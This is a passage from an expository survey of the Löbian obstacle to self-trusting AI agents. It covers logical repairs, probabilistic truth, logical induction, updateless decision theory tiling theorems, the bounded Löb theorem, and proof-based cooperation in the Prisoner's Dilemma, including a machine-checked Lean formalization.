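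1. Suppose one of these axioms is false. Then for some i, there is a proof that mentions no number above i, and its conclusion fails in the world from 0 to i. Take the smallest such i.
2. Since the conclusion fails in that world, at least one axiom used in the proof fails there too.
3. The ordinary axioms all hold there, because the operations never lead to a number above i. So the axiom that fails must be one about reliability.
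4. In that world i has no next number, so the failure must involve some smaller number j. This contradicts the choice of i.

The axioms let the system rely on its own proofs to a considerable extent. If it proves that there is a number with some finitely checkable property, it can conclude that such a number exists. If it proves that every number has some property, it can conclude this for all numbers up to one less than the number that encodes the proof. This range is enormous, because even a thousand-bit proof can have a number around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent could work within such a limit on its guarantees. Willard shows that essentially no consistent system could raise the limit by even one for every sentence.

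The loss of arithmetic is a much more serious problem. A program with one loop inside another may need n × n steps, and a system that can't prove that n × n exists for every n can't prove that the program always finishes. An agent that reasoned with this system could prove very little about its own software or its successor's. There is also little room to improve the system. Willard cites a theorem by Pavel Pudlák that no consistent system can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it also proves that all sums and products exist. He also cites a theorem by Solovay that extends this result to systems that prove only that every number has a next one, provided they have enough other arithmetic.

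Willard, who was not writing about AI, wanted to know how people find the confidence to think at all if no reasonable system can prove its own consistency. He offered these systems as a partial answer.

### Giving up introspection

The last repair concerns logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to describe ideal reasoners. Many of these logics include positive introspection, the axiom that if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. Löb's theorem needs the corresponding property of PA, which is that if PA proves φ, it can also prove that it proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that four standard logics therefore become inconsistent once the agent can consider self-referential sentences. For instance, by Löb's theorem, an agent that believes its beliefs are consistent also believes a contradiction.

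Ahrenbach's two new logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. The usual derivation of Löb's theorem then fails. Whatever the agent knows is still true, and its beliefs are still consistent. In the stronger of the two logics, an agent believes φ only if its knowing φ is consistent with its beliefs.

The new logics are still strong enough to produce an older paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D".

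1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. Hence the agent does not know D.
2. That is what D states, so the logic proves D.
3. In these logics the agent knows everything that the logic proves. So the agent knows D, which contradicts line 1.

This uses no introspection. Ahrenbach proves that the logics are sound for a language without sentences like D, but insists that a realistic agent must be able to reason about such sentences. Dropping introspection also wouldn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system containing PA. Such a system can check any proof it has, so positive introspection holds whether or not the designer wants it.

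### The repairs compared

The table compares each repair against the four wishes: unlimited tiling, coherence about "all", trust in one's own code, and trust in outside copies.

| Repair | What it gives up | Which wishes it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's guarded series | True theorems: every system proves that ZF is inconsistent, and the agents may never press the button | Tiling, though each generation is slightly weaker |
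| Fallenstein's sound series | Trust in a successor's theorems, except those about every number | Tiling, for goals about what must never happen |
| The κ design | Any knowledge of how far the guarantee reaches | Tiling with a single system; the other three only if κ > 0 |
| Weaver's assertibility | The step from "φ is assertible" to φ, and part of classical logic | All except tiling, for actions but not beliefs; tiling needs extra constants and seems to fail the button test |
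| Willard's systems | Multiplication, and for ordinary proofs also addition and the next number | Trust in its own code and in copies, up to a limit |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Positive introspection | None for an agent that can consider the sentence D |

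## Repairs that replace proof with probability

Every agent described so far must prove that an action is acceptable before taking it. People rarely have proofs about the world, so they act on what they think likely, and a practical AI would have to do the same. The Löbian obstacle might come from the demand for certainty. An agent that can't prove its successor right might still conclude that the successor is very probably right.

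### Tarski's theorem

A parent would like to state that everything its successor proves is true. PA can say this only one formula at a time because, by Tarski's theorem, it can't express truth for its own language. A formula for truth would have to satisfy

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. As *Infinitesimally False* explains, the liar sentence makes this impossible in any consistent system to which the diagonal lemma applies.

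Logicians usually respond with a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth only for the languages below it. For an agent, this has the same drawback as the sequence PA+1, PA+2 and so on, since no level covers itself. Another response is to accept that some sentences, including the liar, are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that such a language cannot express which sentences are undefined, and that many harmless statements about the language become undefined too.

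*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, shows that although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a very nearly accurate description of its own probabilities. Christiano had brought the main idea to a MIRI workshop.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let P be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence. P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be distributed over the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. Every theorem then has probability 1, and every sentence the axioms refute has probability 0.

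Once the language has a symbol for P, sentences can mention their own probabilities. P then cannot assign probability 1 to exactly the true statements about its own values, though ideally it would. Let G₁ be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜G₁⌝) < 1". If P(G₁) were below 1, this inequality would be true, so P would assign probability 1 to it and therefore to G₁, a contradiction. If P(G₁) were 1, P would also assign probability 1 to the inequality, which would be false.

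Christiano and his co-authors therefore required only one direction, and only for open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

For example, if P assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 90%, it also assigns 100% probability to the claim that this probability lies between 89% and 91%, or within any smaller positive margin of 90%, but not necessarily to the claim that it is exactly 90%.

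Consider a sentence G that amounts to "you give me a probability below 30%", so that G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

- Suppose P(G) is 20%. This lies between 10% and 30%, so P is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 30%. It is therefore certain of G, and P(G) is 100%, a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is 40%. This lies between 30% and 50%, so P is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is above 30%. G is then certainly false, and P(G) is 0%, also a contradiction.
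- Suppose P(G) is exactly 30%. No open interval that ends at 30% contains 30%, so the condition doesn't make P certain either way.

The same reasoning rules out every value except 30%. If the condition used closed intervals, which include their endpoints, it would rule out 30% too, because P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is at least 30%, and therefore probability 0 to G.

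P assigns a probability of 30% to G, the claim that P(⌜G⌝) is below 30%, yet assigns 100% to the claim that P(⌜G⌝) is within any given margin of 30%. Both can hold because the axioms also fit structures with "infinite" numbers, whose reciprocals are smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In 30% of the structures by weight, P(⌜G⌝) falls short of 30% by such an amount. The paper concludes that Tarski's result arises only because complete certainty requires infinitely precise statements, and that tolerating an infinitely small error avoids it.

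### Why such a P exists, and why no program computes it

The condition has to hold for every sentence at once, so showing that some P satisfies it requires a separate proof. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches that proof.

1. Take the set of all coherent distributions for the given axioms.
2. For each distribution Q in the set, list every true statement of the form a < Q(φ) < b. Let f(Q) contain the distributions that are certain of the whole list when it is about the symbol P.
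3. f(Q) is never empty, because the symbol can simply stand for Q. Any mixture of two distributions in f(Q) is also in f(Q).
4. Since the intervals are open, a small enough change to Q leaves any one statement on its list true. This makes f continuous in the sense that the next step needs.
5. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees a distribution P that belongs to f(P). This P is certain of every statement on its own list, which is the condition.

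We can graph the 30% sentence by putting the probability we suppose P assigns to G on the horizontal axis and the probability G would then deserve on the vertical axis. The height is 1 to the left of 30% and 0 to the right. At exactly 30%, any height from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two parts. The graph crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities agree, at 30%. Kakutani's theorem shows that such a crossing exists for infinitely many sentences at once.

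The theorem gives no method for finding the crossing, and no program could calculate P even roughly. Suppose a program could calculate P(φ) to within 10% for every sentence φ, and answered "yes" when the result was above 50% and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to D". If the program answers "no" to D, PA proves that it does and therefore proves D, so the answer should have been "yes". If the program answers "yes", PA refutes D, so the answer should have been "no". An agent therefore could not use P to make decisions.

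P also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the condition in general. It assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G₁⌝) is below 1, although the value is exactly 1. If P also assigned probability 1 to the general condition and to its own coherence, it would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G₁⌝) equals 1 as well. Similarly, PA's soundness schema may be entirely true although PA can't prove it. The paper leaves open whether P could satisfy some weaker condition and also assign that condition probability 1.

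### Löb's theorem without certainty

Löb's theorem would not apply to an agent that assigned probabilities in this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who published it in April 2013.

Löb's proof relies on the fact that if PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that PA proves it. The probabilistic version is slightly weaker. If P(L) is at least 90%, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜L⌝) is above 89%, or above 89.99%, but not always to the claim that it is at least 90%.

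For example, let L be the sentence "if P(⌜L⌝) is at least 90%, then φ", and suppose the system proves that φ is true whenever φ's probability is high enough. Following Löb's argument, the system can show that φ holds if P(⌜L⌝) is at least 91%. But proving L requires showing that φ holds whenever P(⌜L⌝) is at least 90%, so the argument fails. A smaller margin would also fail, because some gap always remains.

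A simple example shows that no other proof could succeed. The system can prove that ¬⊥ is a theorem and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that P(⌜⊥⌝) is below 1%. This makes the "if" part of "if P(⌜⊥⌝) is at least 90%, then ⊥" provably false, so the system proves the whole statement. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would then prove ⊥, which a consistent system can't do.

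PA cannot prove the corresponding sentence □⊥ → ⊥, so this is a real difference. But it only removes an objection to trust, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong didn't go on to prove that any agent would approve a successor. Describing one's own probabilities accurately isn't evidence that they are good. The existence proof works for any consistent axioms, including PA plus the false statement that PA is inconsistent. The resulting P would assign probability 1 to that false statement and describe this probability accurately. To trust its successor, a parent needs some reason to think that the statements its successor finds probable are usually true.

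### Beliefs as market prices

A usable theory also has to allow for limited computing power. A coherent P gives every theorem probability 1 immediately, however long its shortest proof. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program whose probabilities improve as it runs. The paper treats the probability of a sentence φ on day n as the price of a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover slowly outputs theorems of PA as trading goes on. A trader is a program that decides in polynomial time which shares to buy and sell each day.

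A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

For example, suppose φ costs 40 cents and ¬φ costs 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, knowing only that one of them will pay a dollar. If a logical inductor left gaps like this for sentence after sentence, the trader's gains would have no limit, so the inductor must learn to close them. Similarly, if it kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying shares that pay a dollar about one time in ten. The inductor therefore has to learn a price of about 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits. *Market Logic I* points out that the method assumes classical logic and probability, so it can't be used to argue for them.

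Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also uses a fixed point, but one that a program can find. Each day, it combines a growing collection of traders with limited budgets into one large trader, then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. The search always ends because only finitely many sentences are on the market that day and approximate prices are enough. The permitted gain is at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2 and so on, so the total stays below a dollar.

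Traders must respond smoothly to prices. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 30 cents, the sentence "my price today is below 30 cents" might have no stable price. With smooth trading, the prices of such sentences, one for each day, approach 30 cents.

Logical inductors also learn to believe, in a limited sense, that PA is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches a dollar as n increases. But the price of "PA is consistent", with no limit on length, converges to a value strictly between zero and a dollar, because PA leaves that sentence open. Logical inductors therefore lack the coherence about "all" that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. In the long run, an inductor becomes certain that PA can prove, for each number, that it doesn't encode a contradiction,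 but it doesn't become certain that no number encodes one.

### Trust in future beliefs

Suppose a logical inductor is about to study a conjecture. It expects a 20% chance that it will end up 96% sure of the conjecture, and an 80% chance that it will end up only 6% sure. Today's probability should then be

0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 6% = 24%.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to set their probabilities this way, so that further computation does not shift those probabilities in a direction the inductors could have predicted.

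The self-trust property concerns what the inductor believes now, given what it will believe later. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

In the example, the inductor gives the conjecture only a 24% chance today. But the probability it gives the conjecture today, conditional on later being more than 95% sure of it, is at least about 95%. PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. But a logical inductor can have a similar kind of trust in its later conclusion about a conjecture even while it gives that conjecture a less than even chance.

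The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off at p because a sharp one would require the inductor to trust its later probabilities even where it shouldn't. Let φ be the sentence "on the later day, my probability for φ will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so conditional on that, the inductor should give φ a probability near zero, not 50%. A gradual cut-off also gives some weight to later probabilities very close to the threshold, which lets the theorem hold without requiring trust in this case.

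The property concerns the results of a definite calculation, so it should also apply to an exact copy that runs on another computer and is given the same theorems. It doesn't apply to a successor with a different design.

An agent couldn't safely base its decisions on a logical inductor as it stands. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful deadline. Someone could set every probability it assigns on day 23 to zero and it would still be a logical inductor, but an agent that had to decide about a successor that day would have no protection. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one question, such as whether a particular successor is safe.

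A further difficulty arises when an agent compares its options. Suppose its program will leave a button alone. The agent still has to consider what would happen if the program pressed the button, which is a logically false hypothesis. The inductor's probability for that hypothesis tends to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor's beliefs about what would follow are reasonable.

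### Updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues instead analyze successors in terms of decisions. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A design tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts itself at later times. The definition of trust also covers people deciding whether to modify an AI, and an AI that might interfere with people.

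Many agents fail this test even if they reason perfectly. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a being named Omega, who can predict the agent's choices, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

while refusing is worth nothing. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, it can only lose by paying, so it refuses. If it could modify itself before the flip, it would make itself pay.

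Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason for self-modification. The agent doesn't update its probabilities on what it sees. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays on heads.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each observation separately, which can fail when the choices need to be coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it can't remember what it pressed on the first. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 and green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and earn $5 instead of $10. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the best policy, a list of responses to every possible observation.

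### Three tiling theorems

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. A world that punished agents for running on a particular kind of processor would be unfair. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because another policy always produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted.

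This is a weak form of trust, because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and no part of it has to rely on another. It also goes against the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 makes a new decision for each observation. To prove that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, Demski and colleagues assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent judges it separately. This coordination assumption rules out cases like the two buttons. However, it nearly assumes the conclusion, since the agent's only reason to trust its decisions is the assumption that they don't get stuck on a poor policy.

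The third theorem makes UDT 1.0 reason about its own decision procedure. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying oneself to give a certain response is worth the same as pretending to do so and then giving that response anyway.
- The agent knows that it always follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will lead to.
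- For any two observations, the agent is certain that the response it will judge best for one of them also belongs to the best pair of responses to both.
- If the agent knows only that its later response will be the one from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew what that response was. The paper calls this "Faith in Joint Argmax".

Suppose a robot is considering rewiring itself today so that it will do X tomorrow. The argument then goes as follows.

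1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire today and doing X tomorrow anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair, which combines some action today that involves no rewiring with some response tomorrow.
3. The robot doesn't know which response tomorrow belongs to the best pair. But if it assumes that it will give that response, whatever it is, it expects at least the value of the best pair from its best action today.
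4. The robot is certain that this response is also the one it will judge best tomorrow.
5. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it is certain that it will give the response it judges best. The assumption in line 3 therefore adds nothing to what it already believes.
6. So its best action today without rewiring is worth at least as much as rewiring.

The robot approves its future self without knowing what that self will do or proving that its future conclusions are true. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, but it depends heavily on the last assumption in the list. Suppose a long calculation would show the best available pair to be worth 10. Beforehand, a sensible agent might expect about 8 from whichever pair turns out best, but the assumption requires it to expect at least 10. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you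 know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, and expect that later theorems could relax them only partly. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Combining UDT with logical induction

The third theorem assumes an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 distribution might make this assumption consistent, but no program can compute that distribution. Demski and colleagues therefore start from logical induction, which so far doesn't fit updateless decision theory (UDT) well.

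UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and those of a logical inductor can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a variation on counterfactual mugging, in which Omega's coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega's prediction takes the same practice flips into account, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. UDT already handles both cases when the uncertainty is about a coin. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that bad early beliefs do little harm once it has thought further.

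It isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. One option is the complete list of its current beliefs. But a sentence describing the whole list is longer than any the inductor has assigned a probability so far, so UDT has no probability to use for it. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified logical inductor to deal with this problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues say it was not a very good one, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that further conditions on the inductor's beliefs would make a tiling theorem possible.

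### Estimates that can change

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the rough arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. A number near 10,000 has about a 1 in 9 chance of being prime. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the chances and estimate that both are prime about 1 time in 85. A heuristic estimator is a program that would make such estimates systematically. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it receives a complete proof.

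In principle, an agent could use such estimates to judge a successor it can't prove safe. Löb's theorem concerns what a system proves, so it doesn't directly prevent an estimator from trusting its own estimates. Whether such trust would be consistent depends on how the estimator works, and in 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all the basic properties they wanted.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, a condition that resembles self-trust. If an argument leads the estimator to estimate that a range contains 100 pairs of primes, the same argument should not also lead it to predict that this estimate is five too low, because it should then have estimated 105.

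Meeting this requirement would not make the estimates safe to rely on. The method that predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2 also predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1, with a probability of 100%, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. As Christiano, Neyman and Xu acknowledge, the probabilities leave out the chance that a new argument will overturn the estimate. So even if an estimator put the risk from a rewrite at one in a hundred million, the true risk could be far higher because of a connection nobody had noticed.

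## Whether limits on proof length remove the problem

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proofs of any length, but every real machine stops searching at some point, so the obstacle might come from imagining agents with unlimited time. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents*, some readers objected to its earlier results for this reason and doubted that they would all carry over to finite computations. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky also counted the lack of a good method for bounded agents among the deeper problems.

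The objection is partly right. Here □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, PA can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking the finitely many proofs of at most k symbols. A parent AI needs only these implications if its successor ignores longer proofs.

But the parent's proofs are limited in length too. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a betting game in which a program AI(n) doubles its stake only if it finds a theorem stating that the next program is safe. It reads a finite but unimaginably large number of theorems of PA(n), the nth in a series of increasingly strong systems like PA+1, PA+2 and so on. AI(7) can approve AI(6) but not a copy of itself. A proof that checked every theorem the copy might read would establish whether the copy is safe, but it would be far longer than any proof AI(7) reads.

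### The cost of trusting a limited search

A proof that checks every proof of up to k symbols one by one has a length that grows exponentially with k. But *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) explains that PA can prove "no proof of k symbols ends in a contradiction" using at most some fixed power of k symbols. PA can't define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, and the length of a proof limits how complex its sentences can be. PA can therefore prove that every line of a k-symbol proof is true. The same argument works for conclusions other than a contradiction, so the parent can also use it to prove □ₖφ → φ.

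The guarantee can't have a very short proof, though. PA can express a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of n or fewer symbols". A proof that short would make the sentence false, so if PA is sound, the sentence is true and its shortest proof has more than n symbols. PA has a short derivation of this sentence from the statement that PA has no short contradictions, so that statement can't have a very short proof either. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that its proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0.

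The length of the guarantee determines how long a line of successors can continue. Suppose guaranteeing a successor with a limit of k symbols takes k² symbols. A parent with a limit of 10¹⁶ symbols can then approve a successor with a limit of 10⁸, which can approve one with 10⁴, and two generations later the limit is 10 symbols. If the guarantee takes 1,000k symbols, the line lasts about five generations. If it takes fewer than k, the line can go on forever. For some systems with finitely many axioms, Pudlák reports a length nearly proportional to k, so the constant matters a great deal.

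A successor with stronger axioms is harder to approve. Suppose the parent reasons in a theory T and the successor reasons in T plus the statement that T is consistent. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), the only known way to prove in T that the stronger system has no n-symbol proof of a contradiction is to check every case, which takes a proof exponentially long in n. The paper conjectures that no proofs of length polynomial in n exist.

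### One argument for every limit

A parent may not know how much computing power its successor will have, and would then want a single argument that covers every limit. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, showed that such an argument runs into Löb's theorem again. He circulated the result as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and published the journal version as *A parametric, resource-bounded generalization of Löb's theorem* (Critch, 2019).

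**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let φ(k) be a formula about a number k. If, for some k₁,

PA ⊢ for every k > k₁, □ₖφ(k) → φ(k),

then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, PA proves φ(k) in at most k symbols.

The theorem depends on how economical the proof system is. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, list four assumptions:

- The system can express every computable function.
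- It can write the number k in about log k symbols. Numerals made of strokes would take k symbols, so it needs something like binary notation.
- It allows abbreviations for long expressions.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most Cℓ symbols, where C is fixed, and it can prove that this always works.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols added. Let s be (log k)², which is far smaller than k when k is large. For example, if k is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, s is a million. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most s symbols, then φ(k)".

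1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most s symbols. A few more lines, with some multiple of log k symbols, turn it into a proof of "if L(k) has a proof of at most s symbols, then φ(k)".
2. By the checking assumption, PA can prove in at most Cs symbols that L(k) has a proof of at most s symbols.
3. Together these give a proof of φ(k) with about (C + 1)s symbols, plus a multiple of log k. For large k the total is below k, so □ₖφ(k) is true.
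4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, φ(k) follows.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if L(k) has a proof of at most s symbols, then φ(k). That is L(k) itself, so PA has proved L(k) for all large k at once.
6. This general proof has a fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, PA only has to write in the number k, which takes another multiple of log k symbols. For large k the total is below s, and PA can verify this.
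7. So L(k) does have a proof of at most s symbols, and φ(k) follows. By the same count, the whole proof of φ(k) has fewer than k symbols once k is large enough.

Now let φ(k) state that the successor's plan, which depends on its limit k, is safe. Suppose the parent tries to prove, for all large k at once, that if the successor proves its plan safe, the plan is safe. By the theorem, the parent can do this only if, for every large k, PA already proves the plan safe in at most k symbols. The parent therefore can't get this guarantee in the cases where it would need it.

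In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that infinite computing resources are "not to blame" for the strange behaviour of agents that reason about themselves. He had been suspicious of earlier claims of this because nobody had written up a satisfactory proof. Pudlák's results didn't quite apply, since the agents' statements about proofs often mention the length of those proofs.

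Critch's conclusion is right for arguments that cover every limit on proof length. But if the successor's limit is known, the parent can still get a guarantee for that limit, provided it has the resources to produce one. The theorem also applies only to formal proof. Critch suspected that something similar could happen in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but said this was much harder to state precisely.

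### Two programs that cooperate by proof

The same theorem can help agents that want to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who can't influence each other both defect and get 0.

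Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would defect against a copy with one extra space in the code. Critch and colleagues study a less strict program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(k) searches every proof of at most k symbols and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it defects. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DUPOC(k) by defecting while it cooperates.

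When DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Proving that one cooperates seems to require first proving that the other does, and so on forever, so that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Let φ(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so φ(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for every k from the program's code, as the bounded theorem requires. So for large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and both programs find it.

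The proof the programs find uses the sentence L, "if L has a short proof, the programs cooperate", instead of retracing either search. If L has a short proof, then a slightly longer proof shows that the programs cooperate. That proof is still within their limit, so they find it and cooperate. This argument proves L and is itself short, so L has a short proof and the programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem says that a system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. This blocks self-trust, because a parent needs to prove the first statement for many sentences φ that it can't prove. The same theorem supports cooperation in DUPOC, where the designer wants φ itself. The first statement holds there because finding the proof causes the program to cooperate. A parent can't get the first statement this way, because proving that a rewrite is safe doesn't make it safe.

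Hofstadter argued in 1983 that identical reasoners should cooperate in this game because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, an idea he called superrationality. Programs that cooperate by proof don't have to be identical. Critch also showed that two such programs with different limits on proof length cooperate if both limits are large enough and each search gets a small allowance for the size of the opponent's code.

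### Accepting successors in the same way

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* tests whether an agent could use this trick to accept a successor, in a toy model with no limit on proof length. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on.

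Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, as we would want, but it also accepts every other program, including ones that refuse chocolate. If PA proves the statement for some Y, then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and the statement is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement for every Y.

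A better rule counts the steps it takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y only if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y. X still accepts itself. If PA is sound, X is also a winner, because it can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on.

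The Löbian shortcut now fails by one step. If X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n steps, but the rule needs that conclusion about Y when X is known to be safe for only n steps. The designer still has to assume that PA is sound, and X can't prove that it is a winner. Much as in the κ design, the designer can conclude more than the agent.

### A machine-checked version

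Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the assumptions about proof length with proofs about a specific system, PA with two extra constants for cooperating and defecting. They prove that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that fact in a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This bound is much weaker than the linear one Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough because line 2 above applies it only to proofs of about (log k)² symbols. The system also doesn't need abbreviations.

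Ignoring constants, line 2 now takes (log k)³² symbols. For k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ this is 10⁹⁶, far below k, which is about 10³⁰¹. But (log k)³² exceeds k for all k below 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, except trivially small values. No physical computer could search through proofs of that length. The real threshold may be far lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

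An exhaustive search is infeasible even with a modest length limit. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

The researchers wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 deal with the computation needed to check proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Since Lean checks the proofs, a reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the theory builds on has to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

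The work corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. When the limit on proof length, k, is large, the program defects against everyone. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the conditional true, so by the bounded Löb theorem the proof exists.

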